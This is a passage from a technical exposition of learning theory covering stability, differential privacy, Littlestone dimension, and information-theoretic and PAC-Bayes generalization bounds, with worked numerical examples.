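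The theorem determines whether a problem is learnable, but the rates it gives are poor. If r(n) = 1/√n, it guarantees that the stable learner's training error is within about 3n^(−1/8) of the minimum, a bound of 0.3 for 100 million examples.

A randomized learner can achieve full uniform stability by training on a random subset of √n of its n examples. Any given example is in the subset with probability 1/√n, so replacing it changes the expected loss at any point by at most 1/√n. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to construct a single algorithm that works for every learnable problem. The algorithm searches all possible learning rules for the one with the smallest sum of worst-case excess training error and worst-case instability, but this search is far too large to carry out.

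These guarantees control averages over samples, and weaker forms of stability do not guarantee good high-probability bounds. In one example, two good predictors tie on the sample when n fair coin flips split evenly. After a tie, ERM almost always outputs a predictor that fits the sample but has an excess risk of 1. At n = 10,000, this happens in about 0.8% of samples, even though ERM is stable on average at rate 1/√n. Training on batches and choosing among the resulting predictors with held-out data restores the ln(1/δ) dependence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

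### Training stability in classification

Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, look for a condition that ordinary classifiers meet and that still gives a high-probability bound. Their training stability has two parts, each of which may fail with a small probability q over the sample and the replacement example:

- Adding the replacement to the sample changes the loss at that point by at most β.
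- The old and new predictors have average losses within β of each other on the n − 1 examples that their samples share.

The first part makes the average gap small, again by the swap identity, and the second keeps the training error from varying much between samples. Stability of the risk alone would not be enough, because the memorizing learner's risk hardly changes when one example changes.

If β is of order 1/n and q is exponentially small in n, the probability of a gap above τ provably falls exponentially in nτ². The proof uses an extension of McDiarmid's inequality that allows rare large changes. The constants are large. Even with β = 0, the bound requires about 3.5 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence.

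In the realizable setting, ERM makes no errors on its sample, so the second part of training stability holds with β = 0. The first part fails exactly when the learner errs on the replacement example before training on it, so q equals the expected risk. ERM is therefore training stable under every distribution, with q tending to zero at a uniform rate, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Kutin and Niyogi state this equivalence with an exponentially small q, which is too strong, because under the uniform distribution on [0, 1] with a true threshold of 1/2, the threshold learner's expected risk, and so q, is about 1/(n + 1).

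### Differential privacy

Differential privacy demands that the learner's entire output be insensitive to each example. A randomized learner A is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε′) · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ′.

The probability is over the learner's random choices. The condition protects the people behind the data, since nobody can infer much about any one example from the output. The privacy is called pure when δ′ = 0 and approximate otherwise.

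Privacy implies uniform stability. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss at z is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Applying the definition for each t gives

E[ℓ(A(S), z)] ≤ e^(ε′) · E[ℓ(A(S′), z)] + δ′.

The expected loss therefore changes by at most β = e^(ε′) − 1 + δ′, and the expected generalization gap is at most β. For ε′ = 0.1 and a negligible δ′, this bound is 10.5%. A stable learner need not be differentially private. Regularized ERM's output vector changes only slightly when one example changes, but the algorithm is deterministic, so an observer who sees the exact vector can tell the two samples apart.

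The exponential mechanism is a private version of ERM for a finite class. It outputs h with probability proportional to e^(−ε′k(h)/2), where k(h) is the number of training errors of h. Changing one example changes each k(h) by at most 1. Each weight and the sum of the weights then change by a factor of at most e^(ε′/2), so the mechanism is ε′-private. On average it makes at most (2/ε′)(ln|H| + 1) more training errors than the best predictor. Adding β and choosing ε′ = √(2(ln|H| + 1)/n) bounds the expected excess risk by about

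2√(2(ln|H| + 1)/n).

This is of the same order as the union bound gives, and the proof uses no concentration inequality. For about a million predictors and a million examples, this comes to 1.1%.

### Littlestone dimension and the threshold class

The exponential mechanism needs a finite list of predictors, fixed before the learner sees any data. For thresholds on the real line, every such list fails for some distribution, because D can put all its probability between two neighbouring thresholds on the list. No other private learner works for this class either, although its VC dimension is 1. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019 that a class with a private PAC learner must have finite Littlestone dimension, and thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension.

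The Littlestone dimension d_L is defined using mistake trees. A mistake tree is a complete binary tree with an object at each internal node and edges labeled 0 and 1 leading down from it. A class shatters the tree if, for every root-to-leaf path, some predictor in the class gives each object on the path the label of the edge the path takes from it. d_L is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters. The VC dimension is the maximum depth when all nodes on the same level must have the same object, so it is never larger than d_L.

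For thresholds, the tree can have 1/2 at its root. If the label of 1/2 is 1, the threshold is at least 1/2, and the next object is 3/4. If the label is 0, the next object is 1/4. Each answer leaves an interval of possible thresholds, so the halving can continue forever and d_L is infinite. If there are only a million points, thresholds produce 1,000,001 labelings. A tree of depth m needs 2^m labelings, so d_L is 19, the largest m for which 2^m is at most 1,000,001.

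The Littlestone dimension first arose in online learning, where an adversary presents objects one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. Suppose the learner groups the remaining consistent predictors by the label they give the current object, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the full dimension, since joining their trees under the current object would give a deeper tree. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1, and the learner makes at most d_L mistakes. Bun, Livni and Moran proved in 2020 that every class of finite Littlestone dimension has an approximately private learner, so the classes with such a learner are exactly those that are learnable online.

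### How many examples privacy requires

The 2020 proof needed a number of examples doubly exponential in d_L. Later work reduced this to about d_L⁶ in 2021 and about d_L⁵ in 2026. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reached a nearly linear bound in October 2026. In the realizable setting, it is enough to have order

(d_L · ln(d_L/(ε ε′ δ′)) + ln(1/δ)) / (ε ε′)

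examples, or d_L ln d_L when the other parameters are fixed. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the older bounds, thresholds on a million points need about 47 million examples by the 2021 bound, 2.5 million by the d_L⁵ bound and 56 by the new one.

The proof modifies the exponential mechanism so that the list of candidates can depend on the sample. A candidate may then be on the list only because of one example, and outputting it would reveal that example. Moran and Yan make such outputs very unlikely by rewarding candidates for a property called rank.

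The simplest case is the class of linear subspaces of dimension at most d, where a predictor labels a vector 1 if the subspace contains it. The candidates are the subspaces that the positive examples span, and smaller subspaces get more weight. If we remove an example u, any candidate that depends on u disappears. The remaining examples inside that candidate span a subspace with one dimension fewer, which stays on the list with at least 8/δ′ times the weight. Each smaller subspace replaces at most one lost candidate, so the lost candidates have a total probability of at most δ′/2, which approximate privacy allows. The sample size is linear in d, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space, while the previous bound was quadratic.

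For general classes, the rank measures how much Littlestone dimension remains after we fix a predictor's labels at a few points. One candidate can now replace up to 4(d_L + 1) lost candidates of the next lower rank, which is where the factor ln d_L comes from. The last step of the proof still relies on uniform convergence, because it uses the classical VC bound to get from few training errors to low risk.

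Among bounds that depend only on d_L, this one is optimal up to the logarithm, because some classes have a VC dimension equal to d_L and need that many examples even without privacy. When the VC dimension d is much smaller than d_L, the known lower bound is only of order d + log* d_L. The function log* is the number of times you must take the base-2 logarithm of a number to reach 1 or less, and it equals 5 for every number from 65,537 to 2^65,536. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia asked in 2026 whether a number of examples polynomial in d and log* d_L is always enough, and the question is still open.

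### Replicable learners

A learner is replicable if two runs on independent samples from the same distribution, with the same random bits, output exactly the same predictor with high probability. Replicable learning also requires finite Littlestone dimension, so thresholds on the line, whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, have no replicable learner. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) shows that thresholds become learnable if the definition allows the two predictors to disagree on a small fraction of new objects.

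Exact replicability can require more examples than ordinary learning, even for finite classes. In *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) construct classes for which replicable learning requires (ln|H|)^(3/2)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with ln|H|/ε for ordinary learning. They leave open whether the worst case is closer to (ln|H|)².

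*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) collects the known equivalences between such stability conditions. A class has an approximately private learner if and only if it has a learner whose output has little mutual information with the sample. On countable domains, these are also the classes that have a replicable learner. The equivalences are between properties of classes, so a learner that meets one condition need not meet the others.

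## Mutual information and PAC-Bayes bounds

Uniform stability requires a learner to be insensitive to every example, even in samples that almost never occur. A weaker requirement is that the learner's output W, which may be random even when the sample S is fixed, reveals little about S on average under the actual distribution D. Such a learner has little opportunity to fit the peculiarities of its sample. Information theory provides a measure of how much W reveals about S, called mutual information, and an inequality that uses it to bound the generalization gap.

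### Change of measure

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a reference distribution P is

KL(Q‖P) = E_{x∼Q}[ ln( Q(x)/P(x) ) ],

where Q(x) and P(x) are probabilities, or densities if the distributions are continuous. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if Q and P are the same. If P is uniform over 1,000 items and Q always picks the same item, it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. It is infinite if some event has positive probability under Q and zero probability under P.

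The mutual information I(S;W) is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of S and W from the product of their marginal distributions. Training on one sample and pairing the output with a second, independent sample gives a draw from the product distribution. If the learner ignores its data, the two distributions are the same and the mutual information is zero. When W can take only finitely many values, I(S;W) is at most the entropy of W, which is the average of ln(1/Pr(W)), and the two are equal if the learner is deterministic. Entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible values, so I(S;W) is at most ln|H| nats for a learner that picks from a finite class H.

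The Donsker–Varadhan inequality relates averages under the two distributions. For every function g for which E_P[e^g] is finite,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^g].

To prove the inequality, we reweight P by e^g to get a new distribution P_g with probabilities P(x)e^(g(x))/E_P[e^g]. Expanding the definition shows that KL(Q‖P_g) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[g] + ln E_P[e^g]. The left side is never negative, so the inequality follows, with equality when Q = P_g. We can therefore bound E_Q[g] by calculating ln E_P[e^g] under a convenient distribution P and adding KL(Q‖P), a step called a change of measure.

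### A bound on the average gap

Let Q be the joint distribution of sample and output, let P be the distribution that makes them independent, and let g be s times the gap R(W) − R̂(W), for some s > 0. Under P, the output has nothing to do with the sample, so for each value w the gap is that of a predictor fixed in advance. If the loss of every w is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, this gap has mean zero and parameter σ/√n, and E_P[e^g] ≤ e^(s²σ²/(2n)). The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives

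s · E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ I(S;W) + s²σ²/(2n).

Dividing by s and choosing s = √(2n·I(S;W))/σ gives

E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √( 2σ² I(S;W)/n ).

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound of this kind for an analyst who computes many statistics and reports one of them. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to infinite classes and stated it in terms of I(S;W).

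For losses between 0 and 1, the proof applies Hoeffding's lemma, which gives σ = 1/2, to each fixed predictor separately, as the classical proof does. It then uses the change of measure instead of a union bound. The proof therefore avoids uniform convergence, but it still depends on exponential moments.

For any learner choosing from 2²⁰ predictors with n = 10,000, the mutual information is at most 13.9 nats, so the expected gap is at most 0.026. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound bounds the gap by 0.031 with 99% probability. The two numbers are close because, when we know only the size of the class, the information bound reduces to the earlier bound on the largest of many sub-Gaussian variables.

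The bound is nearly exact in some cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 people guess 100 coin flips and the best makes about 34 errors. Picking the best guesser reveals at most ln 1,000 nats, so the expected gap is at most 18.6 percentage points, and the actual gap is about 16. If the learner instead picks at random among the 100 best guessers, it reveals at most ln 10 nats, so the bound falls to 10.7 points, and the actual gap is about 8.8. Russo and Zou show that for normal variables the bound on the maximum becomes exact as the number of variables grows.

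The information bound can be much smaller than the union bound when one predictor is much better than the rest. Suppose one of the 2²⁰ predictors has a risk of 10% and all the others have 50%. With 10,000 examples, ERM outputs the good predictor on practically every sample. The output therefore contains almost no information about the sample, and the expected gap is close to zero, while the union bound is still 0.031. However, the information depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner usually cannot compute the information bound.

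The argument also covers choices made in several steps. Russo and Zou describe an analyst with data on 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. After looking at plots, the analyst picks one measure, discards half of the genes, and reports the strongest remaining correlation. The reported correlation is one of 6,000 possibilities, so the mutual information between the choice and the data is at most ln 6,000 = 8.7 nats, whatever steps the analyst took. If the analyst had fixed the weight measure in advance and reported the best of the 2,000 genes, the limit would be ln 2,000 = 7.6 nats. If the correlations have the same sub-Gaussian parameter, the exploration raises the bound on bias by only 7%.

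### When the average hides a large gap

The gap between risk and training error can be large on every run even when its average is zero. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (Alabdulmohsin, 2016) gives an example in which the objects are random points between 0 and 1. The learner tosses a fair coin and outputs a predictor that is either right on every training example or wrong on every one, and that guesses at random everywhere else. Its risk is 1/2 and its training error is 0 or 1, so the gap is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability.

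This learner's predictor encodes the whole sample, so its mutual information is infinite. Low information rules out such cancellation. To see this, append one bit b to the output, equal to +1 or −1 according to the sign of the gap. The bit adds at most ln 2 to the information. The proof above, applied to b times the gap, then gives

E|R(W) − R̂(W)| ≤ √( 2σ² (I(S;W) + ln 2)/n ),

a bound that Xu and Raginsky also prove. Alabdulmohsin uses a similar device for a broader result. If the expected gap is small for every bounded loss function, including losses chosen after seeing the output, then the gap is small with high probability.

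We can get a better high-probability bound by applying the change of measure to an event. For an event E, let g equal ln(1/P(E)) on E and 0 elsewhere. Then E_P[e^g] is at most 2, and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality becomes Q(E) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln 2)/ln(1/P(E)). If E is the event that the gap exceeds ε in absolute value, Hoeffding's inequality gives P(E) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²), and therefore

Pr[ |R(W) − R̂(W)| > ε ] ≤ (I(S;W) + ln 2)/(2nε² − ln 2).

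*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves the mutual information bound in four ways. For a fixed gap between training error and true error, the bound on the failure probability falls only in proportion to 1/n, so the sample size needed for failure probability δ grows like 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). For 2²⁰ predictors, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the gap is 0.27, almost nine times the value the union bound gives.

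Bassily and colleagues also show that the factor 1/δ is unavoidable if we know only the mutual information. Let D be uniform over a huge finite set of points, with every label equal to 1. Fix about 2ⁿ/n random subsets, each containing half of the points. If the training points all lie in one of these subsets, the learner outputs the function that is 1 on that subset and 0 elsewhere. Otherwise it outputs the constant 1. The training error is always zero, but the risk is one half whenever the learner picks a subset, which happens with probability between 1/n and 4/n. On those samples the output reveals about n ln 2 nats, but such samples are so rare that the mutual information, which is the average over all samples, stays below a constant.

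### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use the divergence for the observed sample instead of its average over samples, which reduces the dependence on the confidence parameter δ to ln(1/δ). In *Generalization Bounds* (2023), Hellström, Durisi and colleagues trace the approach to work by Shawe-Taylor and others in 1997 and by McAllester in 1998.

The learner outputs a distribution Q over predictors, called the posterior, and draws a fresh predictor from Q for each prediction. Write R(Q) and R̂(Q) for the averages of risk and empirical risk under Q. The bound compares Q with a prior P, another distribution over predictors, which must not depend on the sample. McAllester's bound, for losses between 0 and 1, has a short proof:

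1. Fix a predictor h and let X be its gap, or 0 if the gap is negative. Hoeffding's inequality gives Pr[X ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²). Integrating this tail shows that the average of e^(2(n−1)X²) over samples is at most n.
2. Average over h drawn from P. Since P does not depend on the sample, we can exchange the two averages, and the expected value over samples of E_{h∼P}[e^(2(n−1)X²)] is still at most n.
3. By Markov's inequality, E_{h∼P}[e^(2(n−1)X²)] is at most n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
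4. On every such sample, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with g = 2(n−1)X² gives 2(n−1)·E_{h∼Q}[X²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) for every Q.

The average of X is at most the square root of the average of X². With probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors Q therefore satisfy

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

Markov's inequality adds only a logarithmic term to the bound here because it is applied to an exponential. Only step 3 is probabilistic, and it does not involve Q, so the learner may choose Q after seeing the data, even the Q with the smallest bound. The prior may depend on the unknown distribution D, but the learner must know the prior to compute the bound. It can build a prior from part of the data if it uses only the remaining examples in the bound.

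With a uniform prior over 2²⁰ predictors and a posterior concentrated on one of them, the divergence is 13.9 nats. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the gap is 0.037, slightly worse than the union bound. PAC-Bayes is more useful for infinite classes. Suppose each predictor is described by a weight vector, the prior is a standard normal distribution, and the posterior is the same distribution centered at w. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/2 in any number of dimensions. If ‖w‖ = 5, the divergence is 12.5 nats, less than for the finite class.

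The divergence averaged over samples equals I(S;W) plus the divergence of W's overall distribution from the prior. *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Chu and Raginsky, 2023) states a more general form of this identity. Mutual information is therefore the smallest average divergence that any prior can achieve. The average does not show how much the divergence varies between samples, as in the subset example of Bassily and colleagues. With the best prior, the divergence there is nearly zero on most samples but about n ln 2 when the learner picks a subset. In that case McAllester's bound on the gap is about 0.59, which is valid because the true gap is 0.5.

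The equality case of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality also gives a good learner, the Gibbs posterior. It minimizes R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ over all posteriors Q, and gives each h a probability proportional to P(h)·e^(−λR̂(h)). With a uniform prior and λ = ε′n/2, it is the exponential mechanism from differential privacy. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) report in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that later bounds by Seeger, Langford and Catoni improve on McAllester's and can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n. They also prove that the Gibbs posterior minimizes the Seeger–Langford bound.

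These guarantees concern the average over Q. Hellström and colleagues call a bound on one predictor h drawn from Q a "single-draw" bound. In such a bound, ln(Q(h)/P(h)) replaces the divergence, and the guarantee holds for one learning rule at a time instead of for all posteriors.

### Learners that reveal too much

Many good learners have infinite mutual information between the sample S and the output W. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, 2019) give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution by the sample average. The average is continuous and the sample determines it exactly, so the pairs (S, W) lie on a surface that would have probability zero if S and W were independent. This makes the mutual information infinite. With squared error and k dimensions, each with variance v, the expected gap is only 2vk/n.

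The same problem occurs in classification with thresholds on a line. The threshold learner outputs one of its training points exactly, so the mutual information between its output and the training sample is infinite under a continuous distribution, although its expected risk is at most 1/(n + 1). Rounding the output to a grid would make the information finite, but no fixed grid is fine enough for every distribution.

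Every proper learner that is always consistent with its sample has a version of this problem. Bassily and colleagues proved that for thresholds on N points, any such learner has a realizable distribution under which the mutual information between its output and its sample is at least of order (ln ln N)/n². Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018) improved this lower bound to order ln ln N in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*.

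The proof for deterministic learners is a counting argument. Let N = 2^k. Make a table whose entry for i < j is the learner's threshold when i is the largest point labeled 1, j is the smallest point labeled 0, and all other examples are copies of the leftmost point. Fill in the other half by symmetry and put i on the diagonal. Every entry lies between i and j. Some row of the table then contains at least k + 1 different values, by induction on k:

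- In the part of the table where both points lie in the left half of the domain, some row r has k different values, all in the left half.
- In the part where both points lie in the right half, some column c has k different values, all in the right half.
- The entry in row r and column c is one more threshold. If it lies in the left half, it is new to column c. Otherwise it is new to row r. By symmetry, rows and columns are interchangeable.

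So there is a point r for which about k/2 positions of the other point, all on the same side of r, each produce a different threshold. The hard distribution puts most of its probability on the leftmost point and spreads the rest over r and these positions. Whenever the sample contains r and exactly one of the positions, the learned threshold identifies that position, which gives about ln(k/2) nats of information.

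Bassily and colleagues required r and the other point to be in two particular positions in the sample, which has probability of order 1/n². Nachum and colleagues observed that shuffling the sample before training never increases the information, so they could consider only learners that ignore order, which removes that small factor. They also combined d copies of the threshold class into a class of VC dimension d for which the information is at least of order d · ln ln(N/d).

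The double logarithm grows so slowly that in base 2 it is only 6 for N = 2⁶⁴, so this result alone does not rule out a useful bound. On the real line, however, the information has no upper limit. By contrast, for the class of functions that equal 1 at exactly one point, Bassily and colleagues show that a learner that outputs a random consistent function reveals at most 2 bits, whatever the size of the domain. If the distribution of the objects is known, every class of VC dimension d has a learner that reveals at most order d ln n.

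### A limit of PAC-Bayes

The threshold result leaves open whether an improper learner, or one that makes a few training errors, could reveal less. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) rules this out for PAC-Bayes bounds. For any learner that outputs a posterior Q over classifiers, any sample size and any number K, there is a realizable distribution for thresholds on the whole numbers such that, for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either the risk exceeds 1/4 or KL(Q‖P) exceeds K. The prior may even depend on the distribution.

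Because the prior can depend on the data distribution D, no single distribution is hard for all learners. For a known D, one can choose about 1/ε thresholds that divide D into small pieces, run ERM on those thresholds, and use a uniform prior over them. The divergence is then at most about ln(1/ε). Livni and Moran therefore construct a separate hard distribution for each learner. They use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure, to find a large set of points on which the learner's behavior depends almost entirely on the relative order of the training points, not on their values.

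Let D be uniform over this set, with the true threshold in the middle. A successful learner usually predicts one label at the far left and the other at the far right. Between neighboring training points its probability of predicting 1 is nearly constant, so it must jump by about 1/n or more at some training point. If we move that point without changing the order, the jump moves with it. The posteriors for different positions of this point therefore differ, and no single prior can be close to most of them. The divergence is at least of order ln M/n², up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of points in the set.

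The theorem shows that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot explain why thresholds on an infinite domain are learnable from ln(1/δ)/ε examples. It rules out little on domains of realistic size, because its lower bound on the number of examples grows like log* N, which is 5 for N = 2⁶⁴. On such a domain, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a divergence of at most 44.4 nats, and McAllester's bound on the gap is 5.4% for 10,000 examples and 99% confidence. According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper, reviewers objected that McAllester's bound is not the tightest available. The authors replied that Seeger's bound can also fail, and that the result covers any class that contains the one-dimensional classifiers.

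### Measuring information more locally

Bu and colleagues repair the sample-average example by measuring what the output reveals about one training example at a time. The expected gap is the average over i of the difference between the loss of W on an independent example and its loss on zᵢ. Applying the change of measure to the pair (W, zᵢ) alone gives

E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √( 2σ² I(W;zᵢ) ).

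This bound is never worse than the original. By the chain rule, I(S;W) is the sum over i of the information that W gives about zᵢ when z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁ are known. Since the examples are independent, knowing the earlier ones cannot reduce that information, so the terms I(W;zᵢ) add up to at most I(S;W). The comparison then follows because the square root is concave. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026), a review and extension of these results, organizes bounds of this type by which ones imply others.

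For the average of n normal vectors in k dimensions, I(W;zᵢ) = (k/2) ln(n/(n − 1)), or about k/(2n). The average contains almost no information about any one example, although its mutual information with the whole sample is infinite. The squared error is not sub-Gaussian, but Bu and colleagues only need a bound on the exponential moments of its lower tail. The resulting bound on the gap is about vk√(2/n). For v = k = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.014, while the true gap is 0.0002.

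The square root makes the bound loose. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, assume the central condition, which restricts the exponential moments of the excess loss. The bound is then proportional to the mutual information rather than to its square root, which gives the correct order 1/n in this example.

Per-example information does not help the threshold learner. Its output W equals zᵢ with positive probability. This would have probability zero if W and zᵢ were independent and continuous, so I(W;zᵢ) is infinite as well.

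Chaining is another way to handle continuous outputs. Suppose W lies between 0 and 1 and the loss never changes by more than |w − w′| between w and w′. Let W_j be W rounded down to j binary places. Then W_j reveals at most j ln 2 nats, even if W itself reveals infinitely many. The gap of W is the sum of the changes in the gap from W_{j−1} to W_j, and each change has a sub-Gaussian parameter of at most 2⁻ʲ/√n. Applying the change of measure to every level gives

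E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ Σⱼ 2⁻ʲ √( 2j ln 2/n ) ≤ 1.6/√n.

Chained mutual information bounds use Dudley's method with mutual information in place of the logarithm of the cover size. Chu and Raginsky derive these bounds, as well as the original mutual information bound and PAC-Bayes bounds, from a single change-of-measure lemma.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Two point masses 0.001 apart have a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 but an infinite KL divergence. The replacement helps when a small change in the output changes the loss only slightly. They also describe a problem on which most bounds based on KL divergence fail but uniform stability succeeds. Another approach measures information given a known sample twice as large, which limits the information to n ln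 2 nats.

### Other divergences and the cost of confidence

A different group of repairs keeps the whole sample and removes the factor 1/δ. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, derive many such bounds from one fact, the data processing inequality. If we reduce each outcome to a yes-or-no answer about whether an event E occurred, the divergence between the two distributions cannot increase. What remains is a divergence between two coin flips with probabilities Q(E) and P(E), and solving for Q(E) gives a change of measure. For the KL divergence, this recovers the best inequality already known. For the χ² divergence, the average under P of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)², it gives

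Q(E) ≤ P(E) + √( P(E)(1 − P(E)) · χ²(Q‖P) ).

Since P(E) is at most 2e^(−2nε²), the failure probability now falls exponentially in n, as long as the χ² divergence grows more slowly. For a deterministic learner with finitely many possible outputs, 1 + χ² equals the number of outputs.

Maximal leakage goes further. For a discrete output, it is L = ln Σ_w max_s Pr(W = w | S = s). Replacing each probability Pr(W = w | S) by its largest value over samples bounds the joint probability of any event by e^L times its largest probability for a fixed w. Hence

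Pr[ |R(W) − R̂(W)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2e^(L − 2nε²).

For a deterministic learner, L is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, and the result is exactly the union bound over those outputs. For a randomized learner, L can be much smaller.

For a deterministic learner that may output any of 2²⁰ predictors, with n = 10,000, the bounds on the gap are:

| Method | Measure of dependence | Guarantee | Bound on the gap |
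|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Raginsky | mutual information | average | 0.026 |
| Bassily and colleagues | mutual information | 99% confidence | 0.27 |
| McAllester, uniform prior | KL divergence on the actual sample | 99% confidence | 0.037 |
| Liu and colleagues | χ² divergence | 99% confidence | 0.034 |
| Maximal leakage | worst case over samples | 99% confidence | 0.031 |
| Union bound | number of predictors | 99% confidence | 0.031 |

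The χ² divergence and maximal leakage are at least as large as the mutual information, so they do not help when it is infinite. In the subset example of Bassily and colleagues, every one of the roughly 2ⁿ/n subsets adds to both quantities, however rarely the learner outputs it, so the bounds are large.

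## Conditional mutual information

The threshold learner's mutual information is infinite because a single draw from a continuous distribution carries infinitely many nats. In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) relax this measure by asking how well one could use the learner's output to recognize the training examples among other draws from the same distribution, instead of how much of the sample one could reconstruct.

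### Pairs and coin flips

Draw n pairs of examples, 2n independent draws from D in all, and write Z for the pairs. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample S. The other member is a ghost example that the learner never sees. Write U for the n coin flips and W for the learner's output. The conditional mutual information (CMI) of the learner is

CMI = I(W; U | Z),

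the information that W gives about the flips to someone who already knows the pairs, averaged over Z.

CMI is at most n bits (n ln 2 nats) under every distribution, because mutual information never exceeds entropy and n fair coin flips have n bits of entropy. A learner that ignores its data has a CMI of zero, one that outputs only five of its examples has a CMI of five bits, and one that outputs its whole sample has a CMI of n bits. CMI is also never larger than I(S;W), because W depends on the pairs and the flips only through S.

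The pairs and coins come from the symmetrization proof of uniform convergence, which Steinke and Zakynthinou name as their inspiration. That proof has to cover every labeling the class can produce on the 2n points, while CMI depends only on how much one learner's output changes with the coins.

The threshold learner, which outputs its largest example labeled 1, has CMI at most 2 bits on every domain. Given Z, the coins put the largest example labeled 1 into the sample with probability 1/2, in which case the learner outputs it. Otherwise the learner outputs the next largest with probability at least 1/2, and so on. The output therefore has roughly the distribution of the number of fair coin tosses until the first head, whose entropy is 2 bits. If both members of a pair are labeled 1, the list of possible outputs ends sooner and the entropy is smaller.

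### From information to risk

For pair i, let ρᵢ be +1 if the coin put the first member into the sample and −1 otherwise. Let Xᵢ be the loss of W on the second member minus its loss on the first. Then ρᵢXᵢ is the ghost loss minus the training loss, and the expected generalization gap is the average of E[ρᵢXᵢ] over the pairs.

Now fix Z and apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, comparing the true flips with fresh flips that have nothing to do with W. For losses between 0 and 1, Xᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Under fresh flips the signs are independent of Xᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the exponential moment of (t/n)ρᵢXᵢ by e^(t²/(2n²)). Multiplying over the pairs gives t · E[gap] ≤ CMI + t²/(2n), and the best t gives

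E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √( 2 CMI/n ).

The proof still uses exponential moments, but only of coin flips. Because of the ghost sample, the bound is twice as large as Xu and Raginsky's would be with the same number of nats.

A learner without training errors has a better bound and a simpler proof. Under zero-one loss, if W errs on one member of a pair, that member must be the ghost, so every ghost error reveals a coin. The expected number of ghost errors is n · E[R], which suggests

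E[R(W)] ≤ CMI/(n ln 2).

To prove it, let g be ln 2 times the number of ghost errors, or −∞ if W errs on any training example. Under fresh flips, a pair with one error contributes a factor of 2 to e^g with probability one half and a factor of 0 otherwise, so its average factor is 1. A pair contributes a factor of 1 if it has no errors and 0 if it has two. The logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is therefore at most zero, and the bound follows without any concentration inequality. The memorizing learner attains equality when every label is 1 and the distribution is continuous, since its CMI is n bits and its risk is 1. The threshold learner's 2 bits give an expected risk of at most 2/n, twice the bound from the direct argument. For learners with a few training errors, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove E[R] ≤ 2E[R̂] + 3 CMI/n.

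These bounds control averages, and high confidence is as hard to get from them as from ordinary mutual information. A learner that memorizes its sample with probability p and otherwise outputs a fixed predictor has a CMI of about pn bits, so a small CMI cannot rule out failures of probability CMI/n. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the mean squared gap by (3 CMI + ln 3)/n, and Markov's inequality then gives a bound on the gap that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and scales as 1/√δ. They suggest repeating the training to raise the confidence.

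Several earlier conditions imply a small CMI. An ε′-private learner has a CMI of at most ε′²n/2, so its expected gap is at most ε′. If replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a, the CMI is at most an. Training on √n examples chosen at random from the n satisfies this with a = 1/√n. For n = 100 million, the CMI is at most 10,000 nats and the expected gap is at most 1.4%. These bounds hold even if the output lists all the chosen examples, which would make the ordinary mutual information infinite.

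### Counting labelings

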